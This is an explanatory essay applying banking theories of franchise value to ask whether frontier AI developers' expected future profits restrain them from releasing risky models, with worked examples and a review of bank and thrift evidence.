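# Does Franchise Value Deter Frontier AI Developers from Risky Deployment?

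## What is franchise value, and why might it restrain an AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains and releases AI models at or near the highest current capability. When the company finishes a model, its managers can release it now or hold it back until it is safer. If they wait, the company loses revenue and may lose customers. Releasing it early raises the chance of a serious accident, and a bad enough accident could put the company out of business.

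Franchise value, which banking economists also call charter value, is the present value (the worth today) of the profits a firm expects to earn if it stays in business. Owners lose this value if the firm fails, so a firm with a lot of it has a selfish reason to avoid gambles that could put it out of business, whatever the law requires.

No published work appears to apply the banking theory directly to AI developers. The closest is a law article by Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, on when insurers can make companies more careful, with frontier AI as its test case. Trout works for an insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Extending the theory from banks to AI developers is therefore an inference, and it could fail wherever the two industries differ.

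### Where the idea comes from

The theory began with the puzzle of why federal deposit insurance in the United States seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years, with major trouble appearing only in the early 1980s. Insured depositors get their money back even if their bank fails, so they have little reason to watch the bank or to demand higher interest from a risky one. A bank's owner could therefore make risky loans, keep the gains and leave the insurer with the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. This reasoning implies that insured banks should have taken excessive risks from the start.

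*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that a bank's charter, its licence to operate, was worth keeping because regulation had long limited competition between banks. Before 1970, about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders, and federal law effectively stopped bank holding companies from operating across state lines. As competition grew, Keeley argues, charters lost value and banks took more risk.

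*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and almost no franchise value. Its owners lend to a risky high-tech start-up, knowing they will lose very little if the loan fails. The start-up happens to become its industry's leader, and the bank can now expect years of profit from the relationship. The owners will then probably avoid further loans of this kind and build up the bank's capital.

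FirstRisk's story is awkward for a young industry because FirstRisk acquired its franchise value by gambling, and its owners became careful only once they had that value to lose.

### What counts as franchise value

Profit here means what remains after the firm has covered all its costs, including the return that investors require on their capital. In a competitive market, firms cut prices until little or no such profit remains. A company can therefore have enormous revenue and almost no franchise value. Firms with franchise value usually have something rivals cannot easily copy, such as better technology or scarce talent.

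Demsetz and colleagues measure it by subtraction:

franchise value = market value − replacement cost

Market value is what the firm's assets are worth as a going business, which they approximate by adding the total price of its shares to the book value of its debts. Replacement cost is what it would cost to rebuild the firm today, which they approximate by taking the book value of its assets and subtracting goodwill, the amount the firm paid above book value when it bought other businesses. They subtract goodwill because that premium is itself part of franchise value. In their example, a bank has a market value of $520 million and a replacement cost of $500 million, so its franchise value is the difference, $20 million.

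Franchise value differs from market capitalisation, which is the price of all the shares. If the bank in the same example owes $480 million, its shares are worth $40 million. Of that, $20 million is franchise value and $20 million is ordinary assets left over after the debts. Treating the full $40 million as franchise value would give twice the correct figure.

An AI developer's balance sheet includes cash, chips and buildings. A trained model is a similar asset to the extent that the company could pay to train it again. Franchise value is the further profit the company expects because customers depend on it or because competitors cannot match its models. If competitors can match them within months, this profit may be small. Franchise value is harder to measure for a company whose shares do not trade publicly, as Demsetz and colleagues warn about banks.

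Reputation is one source of franchise value. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what developers study and why, companies with better reputations for safe development will probably find it easier to attract staff and customers, and safety research might reduce the damage a large incident does to a company's name. But franchise value also depends on competition, so a trusted company in a price war may earn no extra profit, and a disliked company may still earn plenty if it has no serious rival.

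### Who pays when something goes wrong

*Limited liability* means that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. If a restaurant company fails, its creditors can take the ovens but not the owner's house. *External harm* is loss from an accident that falls on people other than the firm's owners, such as a kitchen fire that burns the flat upstairs. If the fire does $400,000 of damage and the company has only $50,000, the company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. The $350,000 it cannot pay does nothing to make its owner careful.

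Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, put this into a model. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

An owner who is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Because y is smaller than L, the owner takes too little care, and takes none if y is small enough. This holds under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause. A negligence rule, under which they pay only if they were careless, gives a stronger incentive because proper care frees them from paying anything, but it also fails when assets are small enough. Large firms can have this problem too. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause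 losses in the billions.

Franchise value increases what the utility's owners stand to lose. Suppose they also expect future profits worth $900 million today. Ruin would now cost them $1 billion, ten times as much as before, so they have reason to spend far more on safety. But if the accident would do $5 billion of damage, they still don't count four-fifths of it when deciding how much to spend.

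Economists have modelled this "survival motive", which can lead a firm to take more care or less. Trout reports work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which an insolvent firm's owners lose both its assets and its future profits. When accident costs are the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take even more care than a firm with ample money would. When poor earnings are the main threat, it takes less care than Shavell's problem alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

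*The Judgement Proof Opportunity*, an economic analysis of hazardous industries, reaches the more sceptical conclusion that market power never fully offsets the harm that judgment-proof firms impose on others. Because market power is a common source of franchise value, this suggests that high profits alone would not remove the need for outside checks.

Three more terms describe what a regulator can do.

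- *Forbearance* is a decision to let a firm that fails the regulator's standards continue operating. An inspector finds the restaurant's kitchen below code and lets it serve dinner while the owner saves up for repairs.
- *Suspension* takes one model or activity out of service while the company continues. The inspector seals the deep fryer, and the restaurant sells salads.
- *Closure* ends the firm's operation under its present owners, by liquidation, sale or a government-appointed manager. The restaurant shuts for good, or somebody else takes over the kitchen.

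Owners lose some income in a suspension, but they can lose the whole franchise in a closure, even if the business survives under a new owner. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures its deposits, typically looks for a buyer for the whole bank. Demsetz and colleagues note that even such a sale is unlikely to preserve the full value of the bank's long-standing relationships with borrowers.

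### Does value make a company careful or hurried?

One view is that a valuable company restrains itself because an accident could ruin it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first in a series of research reviews that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, contains a cautious version of this view. According to the report, releasing risky models without adequate safeguards "could damage user trust and company reputation" over the long term, which might lead companies to invest more in safety than short-term competition would suggest.

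How much this restrains a developer depends on who gets hurt. Trout separates accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm strangers. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the company some incentive to make it safer. Strangers aren't buying the product, so the company's incentive to protect them depends much more on liability. Trout also expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives developers a shared interest in safety, but each developer's own incentive is weak because a careless developer would bear only part of the damage.

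The opposing view is that a company defends its value by shipping fast, and that its value makes regulators more lenient. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* explains that training a leading model costs a great deal once, while serving each further user costs little. GPT-4, for example, cost an estimated $40 million to train and costs a few cents per query. The leader can therefore capture a large market quickly, so a developer that could take the lead by cutting corners on testing has a strong incentive to do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "delaying model releases for additional testing risks losing market share to less-cautious competitors".

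One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicted that market forces would likely push firms to release models that the firms themselves believed would probably do outsized harm. The 2025 review acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on theory and on evidence from other industries, such as early commercial aviation.

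Theoretical results are also mixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full benefit of its safety spending. A frontier developer that sells access to its models is in the supplier's position.

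The 2025 review warns that companies may take excessive risks if they expect governments to find their failure too costly to allow, though it calls the empirical evidence on this effect mixed. Trout argues more generally that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse a bailout to a critical sector. A developer whose models run in hospitals and banks might reasonably count on being bailed out.

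Both pressures can act on the same company. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may have some profit motive to develop safe AI, if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort their calculation. The two views differ mostly over which danger the people who decide on a release consider larger. Franchise value should lead them to slow down if they think an accident is the most likely way to lose it, but it gives them a reason to hurry if they think the greater threat is a faster rival.

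### The developer's decision and the regulator's

Franchise value raises the behavioural question of whether developers with more to lose take fewer risks when they release models. The answer depends on how large the franchise is, how likely an accident is to destroy it, and what the company gains by releasing early. There is also a policy question of whether a regulator should choose forbearance, suspension or closure when a valuable developer fails a safety standard.

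A regulator deciding whether to give a developer's owners time to repair a fault needs some view of whether franchise value restrains developers. If it does, leaving the owners in place preserves their reason to be careful, and there is a case for giving them that time. If it does not, waiting mainly prolongs other people's exposure to the risk. The regulator must also consider the public's loss of a useful service and the possibility of harm far greater than the company could ever repay.

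When a developer's owners expect forbearance from the regulator, they do not expect to lose their franchise after an accident, however large, so the franchise gives them less reason to be careful.

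## When do future profits outweigh a gamble?

Suppose a frontier developer has finished a model that may be dangerous. Releasing it now, without further safety work, earns the company an extra profit g. With probability p the early release leads to an accident, and the accident destroys a share L of the company's franchise value V. (L is a fraction between 0 and 1 here, not the dollar loss in Shavell's model.) The owners then lose p × L × V on average, so a company that cares only about its owners' expected wealth holds back if

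g < p × L × V

This inequality is the restraint condition. Dividing both sides by L × V gives the accident probability above which the company holds back:

p > g / (L × V)

In this example, g is $20 billion and V is $1,000 billion, figures chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates for any company. If an accident would be fatal to the company, L is 1 and the company holds back once p exceeds 2 percent. If an accident would cost it a tenth of its franchise value, L is 0.1 and it holds back only once p exceeds 20 percent. Owners who expect a trillion dollars of future profit can therefore be willing to accept almost a one-in-five chance of an accident, as long as they expect the company to keep most of its value afterward.

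Doubling both g and V does not change these thresholds. So a developer that becomes more valuable will be more careful only if its franchise value grows faster than the gains from a risky release.

The condition does not include harm to people outside the company. Suppose a fatal accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would do $5 trillion of damage to other people, and the company could pay for none of it. The owners expect to gain $20 billion and lose $10 billion, so they release the model. Other people expect to lose $50 billion, so the expected net loss for the owners and everyone else combined is $40 billion.

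### Why banks may choose extremes

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, applied this kind of reasoning to insured banks, which lose a valuable charter when they become insolvent. Marcus objected that the standard view, in which an insured bank does best for its owners by exploiting the insurance, ignores this loss. Once the owners count it, their best policy may be extreme caution or extreme risk, and extreme risk is more likely to be the better choice as the charter loses value. Marcus therefore warned that deregulation, by making it easier for new banks to enter, could increase insolvencies.

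Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues (1991), in *On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank*, show why the bank avoids intermediate levels of risk, using a model that includes Marcus's as a special case. A bank with $100 of assets, funded by $5 of owners' capital and $95 of insured deposits, cannot fail if it puts $5 or less into risky assets, because the capital covers even a total loss. Beyond $5, the bank starts to endanger its charter, the deposit insurer starts to bear part of the possible loss, and each extra dollar of risk does more for the owners than the one before. So if exceeding $5 benefits the owners at all, putting the full $100 into risky assets benefits them most.

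A bank is more likely to choose safety when it has more capital or a more valuable charter, and more likely to gamble when its assets are more volatile. Ritchken and colleagues also find that an intermediate level of risk can be best when the bank can change its investments before the next audit. By analogy, a developer that can withdraw a model after release might first give access to a few customers, an option that the simple restraint condition leaves out.

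### When the choice comes round every year

A developer releases many models, and each release is another chance to gamble. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that collects insured deposits in every period and invests them in either a prudent asset or a gambling asset. The prudent asset has the higher average return, but the gambling asset pays more if it succeeds. The regulator cannot fully observe the bank's choice. At the end of each period, it inspects the accounts and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors.

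The bank stays prudent if

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V_P

where:

- π_G is the profit the bank expects this period if it gambles, and π_P is the profit it expects if it is prudent.
- θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds, so 1 − θ is the probability that it fails and the bank loses its franchise.
- δ is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar that arrives next period.
- V_P is the value of a bank that is prudent in every period, which equals π_P / (1 − δ).

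The no-gambling condition comes from comparing two banks. One is always prudent and is worth π_P / (1 − δ). The other always gambles, so it survives each period only with probability θ and is worth π_G / (1 − δθ). Requiring the prudent bank to be worth at least as much, then rearranging, gives the condition. It is the restraint condition for a fatal accident, with the extra profit π_G − π_P as g, the chance of failure 1 − θ as p, and the discounted future value δ × V_P as V.

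Suppose a prudent bank earns $10 million a year and δ is 0.9, so V_P is $100 million. A gamble that fails one time in ten has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $9 million. If the gamble would add $6 million to this year's profit, the bank refuses it. Now suppose competition cuts the prudent profit to $5 million. V_P falls to $50 million and the expected loss to $4.5 million, so the bank accepts the same gamble.

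Patience matters as much as profit. If the owners of the original bank had a discount factor of only 0.5, they would value it at $20 million and accept any gamble of this kind that added more than $1 million to one year's profit. As δ approaches 1, the gain needed to persuade them grows without limit.

### Rules that reduce future profits

A common way to make banks safer is a capital requirement, which forces owners to fund a minimum share of the bank with their own money. They lose that money if a gamble fails, so the requirement gives them a reason to be careful. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that capital is expensive. If it costs more than the bank earns by investing it, the requirement reduces profit in every future year, which lowers franchise value. When owners are patient enough, the loss of franchise value outweighs the incentive to be careful, and a higher requirement makes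 gambling more attractive.

When the rule applies to every bank at once, their combined demand for capital raises its price, which cuts franchise value further.

In the main version of the model, a large enough capital requirement still stops the gambling, but at an unnecessarily high cost. Banks compete for depositors by offering higher interest, which gives away the profits that would have kept them careful. A bank that intends to gamble has even more reason to raise its rate, because it expects to earn more on each extra dollar of deposits. Hellmann and colleagues therefore propose a ceiling on deposit rates. They show that a ceiling combined with a lower capital requirement can prevent gambling while leaving banks better off and depositors no worse off than a capital requirement alone. When they extend the model so that the cost of capital and the return on loans can change, borrowers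 might end up worse off.

Deposit-rate ceilings also cause problems. After the oil shock of 1973, inflation rose above the American ceiling, which encouraged depositors to move their money elsewhere. Banks that could not compete on interest competed instead by giving away toasters and opening branches. Hellmann and colleagues suggest a looser ceiling, set above the rate that prudent banks pay but low enough to stop a gambling bank from bidding for more deposits. They also suggest limiting how fast banks can grow, because a gambling bank profits by growing fast.

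AI developers have no deposit rates to cap, but the warning about costly rules still applies. In the example at the start of this section, a safety rule that reduced V by a tenth, to $900 billion, would raise the threshold for a fatal accident from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent, making the developer slightly more willing to gamble. If the rule also halved the gain from a risky release, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 percent. A limit on how widely a developer can release an untested model could work this way, because it would remove much of g while leaving most of the future profit from safe models.

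### Why restraint fails near ruin

Gambling for resurrection means taking large risks when nearly ruined, because owners keep the gains and others bear the losses. Suppose a company has $80 million and owes $100 million at the end of the year. If it does nothing, it fails, and its creditors share the $80 million. Its managers could instead stake the whole sum on a project that has a 20 percent chance of paying $200 million and otherwise pays nothing. The project pays $40 million on average, half of what it costs.

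| Who receives what ($ million) | Do nothing | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Average if the company gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Creditors | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The owners gain $20 million on average, and the creditors lose $60 million.

Future profits make this worse. If surviving also preserved a franchise worth $300 million, success would be worth $400 million to the owners, and the gamble would be worth $80 million on average. The owners have no other way to save the franchise, so the more it is worth, the more they want to gamble. The same $300 million would give a healthy company a reason to refuse.

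A two-period example in Ritchken and colleagues shows how a bank can protect its charter after a gain but gamble after a loss. The bank has assets of 100, deposits of 99 and a charter worth 6 percent of deposits. Its risky investment rises or falls by 20 percent in each period, with equal probability. Of the opening moves they compare, the best is to put seven-eighths of the assets at risk. If the investment rises, the bank has 117.5 and moves everything into safe assets to protect its charter. If it falls, the bank has 82.5, less than it owes, and puts everything into the risky investment, because a rise would bring its assets back to 99. Ritchken and colleagues add that an insolvent bank may even choose projects that lose money on average, if they are volatile enough.

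In the restraint condition, V should therefore be what the owners expect to keep by waiting. If they believe there is a 99 percent chance that the company will fail anyway, a $1,000 billion franchise is worth only $10 billion to them. That is less than the $20 billion they could gain from a risky release, so they would choose the release even if it were certain to cause an accident. A developer that expects to run out of money before its next funding round could be in this position, even if its models could eventually become very profitable.

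A whole industry can switch to taking risks in a similar way. In *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, Suarez (1994) lets a charter's value depend on the bank's own profits and chances of survival rather than fixing it. The bank's best policy then jumps from safe to risky. Small changes in competition, interest rates or supervision can build up with little visible effect until banks switch to the risky policy. Suarez offers this as a possible explanation for the sudden solvency problems of American banks in the 1980s. Under perfect competition the charter is worth nothing, so the threat of closure doesn't affect the bank's choices.

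Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator closes every insolvent bank at the next inspection, which rules out gambling for resurrection. Their no-gambling condition applies to banks that still have something to lose.

### Objections from banking

#### More competition can make banks safer

The theory so far implies that competition makes banks riskier by reducing their franchise value. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that this conclusion is fragile, because other incentives can make banks riskier as their markets become more concentrated. They also describe the evidence as "mixed".

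Their argument depends on how the bank's borrowers behave. A bank with little competition can charge high interest on its loans. Borrowers facing higher rates choose riskier projects, because they need a bigger success to make a profit and can default if they fail. More competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers choose safer projects and fewer loans go bad. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, extend the theory to banks that can hold bonds as well as loans.

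Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008) reply in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that the 2005 model assumes all loans default together. If only some default, the interest on the others helps the bank absorb its losses, and competition reduces that interest. Suppose a bank has no capital, pays nothing for its deposits and loses half the principal on every bad loan. If it charges 10 percent interest, it survives as long as no more than about 17 percent of its loans default. At 5 percent interest, the limit is about 9 percent. So although competition makes defaults rarer, it also leaves the bank less able to absorb them.

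Which effect is larger depends on how much competition there already is. Martinez-Miera and Repullo prove that once there are enough banks, adding more raises the risk of failure. For less competitive markets they rely on numerical solutions, which generally give a U-shaped relationship, with new entrants making banks safer in a very concentrated market and riskier in a very competitive one. The U shape remains when they add a franchise that banks lose if they fail.

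At the concentrated end of the U, more competition reduces risk because borrowers choose safer projects when interest rates fall. Frontier AI is also concentrated, with only a few developers, but there is no obvious reason a business would use an AI model more safely because it paid less for access. The cushion has a closer parallel, since a developer with healthy profits can more easily afford safety work. The objection casts doubt on using market power as a sign of safety, but it does not undermine the restraint condition for gambles that the company itself chooses.

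#### Profitable firms can gamble on a larger scale

Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, raise a more troubling objection. Before the 2008 crisis, the Swiss bank UBS had a wealth management business that earned a stable return of more than 30 percent on its capital. Within two years it built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and in 2008 it lost over $50 billion and needed a rescue. On the usual theory, a bank with such a valuable business should have avoided putting it at risk.

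Their explanation is that the usual models fix the size of the gamble. In their model, a bank has a profitable core business and can borrow to make side investments. The extra gain from a risky side investment grows with its size, while the core profit the bank could lose stays the same. A large enough gamble is therefore worth taking if the bank can raise the money and the new lenders would recover enough in a bankruptcy to lend at a low interest rate. Lenders limit the bank's borrowing because its owner might run off with part of the assets, but they will lend more to a bank with higher core profits, since its owner has more reason to stay.

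Putting illustrative numbers into their formulas shows how this can reverse the usual result. Suppose the risky side investment has a 95 percent chance of paying 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing everything, while a safe one always pays 1 percent. The owner could run off with assets worth 8 percent of the total, and the new lenders recover 90 percent of their money if the bank fails. The figures in the table are per $100 of core business.

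| Core profit | Smallest gamble worth taking | Largest gamble lenders will fund | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.50 | $13 | $2 | Stays safe |
| $10.00 | $15 | $40 | Gambles |

The richer bank needs a slightly larger gamble to make the risk worthwhile, as the traditional theory suggests. But it can borrow twenty times as much, so it gambles and the poorer bank does not. Martynova and colleagues also show that such a bank may work harder to make its core business profitable because this lets it take a larger risk elsewhere. A company that manages one product carefully may therefore still be careless with the next.

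This result holds only if the bank can choose the size of its gamble and some of its lenders have agreed their terms beforehand. If the size is fixed or borrowing limits are tight, higher profits restrain the bank as before. Martynova and colleagues themselves treat this restraint as the accepted main effect.

A developer with a successful product could likewise raise money for a larger and riskier one, and g would then rise along with V. The parallel is weaker when the money comes from new shareholders, because they lose their investment if the gamble fails and can demand better terms before investing. The developer can still gamble at the expense of strangers, who have not agreed to the risk.

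### What must hold for the condition to work

The restraint condition depends on four assumptions about the developer. The first is that it sees the risk. In the original example, a developer facing a fatal accident holds back once p exceeds 2 percent. If the true probability is 5 percent but its managers believe it is 1 percent, they will release the model, however valuable the company is. Martynova and colleagues doubt that banks before 2008 simply failed to see the danger, citing evidence that mortgage lenders knew of the risks and that prices partly reflected them. They add that a firm with a lot to lose should be especially wary of a danger it does not understand. But this applies only if managers admit that they do not understand the danger, and a new model may have abilities that its developer's tests never reveal.

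Deterrence also depends on the company actually losing its franchise after an accident. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, an insolvent bank always loses its charter. Suarez starts from the same rule but also considers one that lets shareholders keep a failed bank open by putting in new capital. A developer might keep its franchise after an accident because nobody can trace the harm to its model, customers have nowhere else to go, or the regulator chooses to be lenient. If its owners expect to lose everything in half of all accidents and nothing in the rest, the average L is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 2 percent to 4 percent.

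Future profits deter a gamble only if the people who decide on the release own enough of those profits. In Martynova and colleagues' model, the bank's owner also manages it, so the interests of owner and manager don't diverge. Suppose instead that a chief executive owns 0.1 percent of the developer and will receive a $50 million bonus for an early release. Her share of the immediate gain is $20 million, so she stands to receive $70 million. A fatal accident would cost her $1 billion, so she would hold back only if its probability exceeded 7 percent. The other shareholders would want her to hold back above 2 percent. An executive who expects to leave and sell her shares before any accident could happen has even less reason to wait.

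Finally, waiting must not itself erode the franchise. If holding the model back would cost the developer a share w of its franchise value, perhaps because customers move to a rival, the condition becomes

g + w × V < p × L × V

With w at 3 percent, waiting costs $30 billion on top of the $20 billion in lost profit, so the developer holds back from a potentially fatal release only if p exceeds 5 percent. A larger franchise adds little deterrence, because a higher V raises the cost of waiting as well as the expected loss from an accident. Even if V were so large that the $20 billion no longer mattered, the developer would still accept any probability of a fatal accident below 3 percent.

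## Have firms with more to lose taken fewer risks?

American banks with more franchise value generally took less risk in the 1980s and early 1990s. The pattern weakened in later years, and among the largest banks, those with more franchise value took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the research covers banks because they publish detailed accounts and fail often enough for economists to compare those that failed with those that survived. There is less evidence from oil drilling and aviation, but those industries are in some ways more like AI.

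### Large American banks

Keeley studied 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured franchise value by dividing the market value of each company's assets by their book value. A ratio above 1 means investors think the business is worth more than the assets on its books.

Keeley measured risk partly by the interest rate that banks paid on large certificates of deposit. These are fixed-term deposits too big for insurance to cover in full, so their holders demand more interest from a bank that might fail. Keeley also looked at each bank's capital ratio at market prices, which is the market value of its shares as a percentage of the market value of its assets.

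Measures of bank risk rose as charter values declined. According to *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005), this finding made theoretical models of franchise value more credible. It was also consistent with the bank failures that followed, which averaged almost 100 a year in the United States during the 1980s, the highest rate in fifty years.

Part of the link between charter value and capital is arithmetic, because the market value of a bank's shares enters both measures. Suppose a bank has book assets of $500 million and debts of $480 million. If its shares are worth $20 million, its ratio of market value to book value is 1.00 and its capital ratio at market prices is 4 percent. If investors become more optimistic and the shares rise to $40 million, the ratios rise to 1.04 and 7.7 percent, although the bank operates as before. The interest rate on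 certificates of deposit avoids this problem because it is not calculated from the share price.

Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 publicly traded holding companies from 1986 to 1994, which together held a little less than half of American banking assets. They used the same ratio for franchise value, but their main measure of risk was volatility, or how much a company's share price moved from week to week. They measured franchise value at the start of each year and volatility over the following year, so any link between them was more likely to reflect the effect of value on risk than the reverse. They also controlled for company size and income growth in the states where each company operated.

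When a bank's franchise value was higher by 1 percent of its assets, its volatility was about 3.6 percent lower. At that rate, if a bank with no franchise value had the sample's average volatility of 33 percent a year, a similar bank with a franchise worth 5 percent of its assets would have a volatility of about 27 percent. When Demsetz and colleagues compared each bank only with itself in other years, the estimate fell to about 2.9 percent.

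The effect is modest. Most banks in the sample had similar franchise values, and a bank one standard deviation above the average would have about 11 percent less volatility. Volatility across the sample ranged from about 10 percent to more than 180 percent, so most of the variation must have had other causes.

The study also found that the valuable banks made themselves safer by holding more capital and spreading their loans more evenly across types of borrower. It found no sign that they lent less overall or made fewer commercial and industrial loans, which are relatively risky. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that banks find it costly to change their lending. They add that some caution may not show up in the figures, because lending relationships are themselves a source of franchise value. Still, the valuable banks appear to have reduced their risk without giving up much of their main business.

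Executives may own too little of a company to share its owners' fear of losing it. Demsetz and colleagues report that the effect of franchise value remained important in related work that controlled for managers' share of the bank.

### Why share prices can mislead

The ratio of market value to book value includes more than franchise value. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, breaks the market value of a bank's assets into four parts:

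market value = book value + R + G + P

where:

- R is the extra profit the bank expects from its existing business.
- G is the value of its future opportunities.
- P is the value to its owners of the government's guarantee to depositors.

Franchise value is R + G. The ratio also includes P, which can make a bank with no franchise value look as if it has some. Suppose a bank has $500 million of assets and earns no extra profit, but the guarantee lets it borrow so cheaply that its owners are $10 million better off. Its ratio is 1.02, the same as the average in Demsetz and colleagues' sample.

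The guarantee is worth more to the owners of a riskier bank, because the insurer is more likely to have to pay. This raises the ratio at risky banks and makes franchise value look less effective at deterring risk than it is. A common remedy for a badly measured variable is to replace it with a prediction from related facts. Gan points out that the usual version fails here, because the value of the guarantee tends to fall as franchise value rises.

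Other problems bias the result in the opposite direction. A fall in a bank's share price lowers the ratio and tends to be followed by more volatile prices. A bank in trouble can therefore show both low franchise value and high risk even if its managers have not changed their behaviour. Measuring the ratio at the start of the year helps, but a bank already in trouble in January may have volatile shares all year.

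Using bad loans to measure risk creates a similar problem. Bad loans reduce earnings, which lowers the share price, so a link between low value and bad loans appears automatically. Managers also have limited control over how many loans go bad or how much the share price moves, so neither measure necessarily shows what risks they chose to take.

The early studies disagreed. Gan notes that the results of Saunders and Wilson (1996) and Galloway and colleagues (1997) varied with the years they studied. Gorton and Rosen (1995) found that the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit the franchise value explanation.

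### Texas thrifts after the property crash

Gan's own study avoids most of these problems by examining a sudden shock that wiped out profits. It covers thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, which take insured deposits and lend mainly to people buying homes. The Texas economy depended heavily on oil, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. That year, a new federal tax law also made property less attractive to investors. At the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The average city thrift in Texas went from a profit of 0.22 percent of its assets in 1984 to a loss of about the same size in 1986.

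The thrifts had not caused the fall in oil prices or the change in the tax law, so their reactions come close to a natural experiment. The theory predicts that once current profits disappear, thrifts with good prospects will avoid risk to preserve those prospects, while thrifts with poor prospects will gamble. The gap in risk between the two groups should therefore widen after the shock. Testing for a wider gap also cancels out errors in measuring the gap if they are similar before and after the shock.

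Few of these thrifts had publicly traded shares, so Gan measured franchise value using profits from 1984, before the crash. To reduce measurement error, Gan kept only the part of those profits that local conditions and the thrift's own characteristics could predict. The number of thrifts in the same town was an important predictor. City thrifts with more local competitors earned less, which supports the claim that competition reduces franchise value.

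Gan measured risks that thrifts took deliberately. One was direct investment in property, where a thrift owned part of a development instead of only lending to home buyers. A thrift might put as little as $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the project far more, so even a small direct investment could indicate a large exposure. Gan also measured brokered deposits, which are savings that brokers collect from around the country and place in large bundles. A thrift had to offer high interest rates to attract this money, and then make risky investments to cover the interest.

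| Percentage of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Other states, 1984 | Other states, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, average | 0.96 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Brokered deposits, average | 3.96 | 7.68 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Brokered deposits, gap between 90th and 10th percentiles | 11.82 | 24.44 | 2.86 | 2.85 |

Both kinds of risk roughly doubled in Texas and changed little elsewhere. The last row shows that Texas thrifts also came to differ more from one another, as the theory predicts. This alone does not prove that franchise value was the cause, because the same would have happened if some thrifts had started gambling at random.

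Gan therefore checked which thrifts had changed their behavior, and found that city thrifts with higher predicted franchise value were less likely to increase their direct property investment or to fail. During 1986 and 1987, each extra percentage point of predicted profit reduced direct property investment by about 0.6 percent of assets, compared with the pattern in other years. This effect is fairly large, since the average city thrift had 2.7 percent of its assets in direct property investment at the end of 1987, but a percentage point was also a large difference in profit for these thrifts.

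Rural thrifts showed no similar effect. Gan believes that the crash largely missed them, because developers had overbuilt mainly in the cities. This makes it less likely that the city result came from a general difference between profitable and unprofitable thrifts.

The results for brokered deposits were weaker and less certain. Outside the crisis years, Gan found no reliable link between franchise value and the level of risk. Franchise value was also a poor predictor of which thrifts would fail, perhaps because regulators let some insolvent ones stay open.

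Of the 14 thrifts with more than $1 billion in assets, five (36 percent) failed, compared with 10 percent of the whole sample. When Gan counted failure as the most extreme form of risk-taking, franchise value did not restrain direct property investment at these large thrifts. This is what one would expect if they believed they were too big for the government to close. But the result disappeared when Gan treated the failures separately, and it is hard to conclude more from only 14 thrifts.

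Thrift managers also tended to own more of their firms than bank managers did, so they had more of their own money at stake when they took risks. This made Texas a favorable setting for testing whether franchise value deters risk-taking.

### Booms, crashes and very large banks

The evidence from good times does not fit well with the idea that franchise value makes banks careful. If the idea is right, owners should be most careful when their banks are worth most.

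*An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives* (Saunders and Wilson, 2001) presents evidence that charter value may itself come from risky activities, so a bank that avoided them would be safer but less valuable. Saunders and Wilson also find that the link between charter value and capital depends on the state of the economy. During an expansion, a valuable bank can easily raise money from shareholders to pay for growth, so charter value and capital rise together. During a contraction, the relationship may reverse. Researchers who studied only an expansion could therefore mistake easy fundraising for caution.

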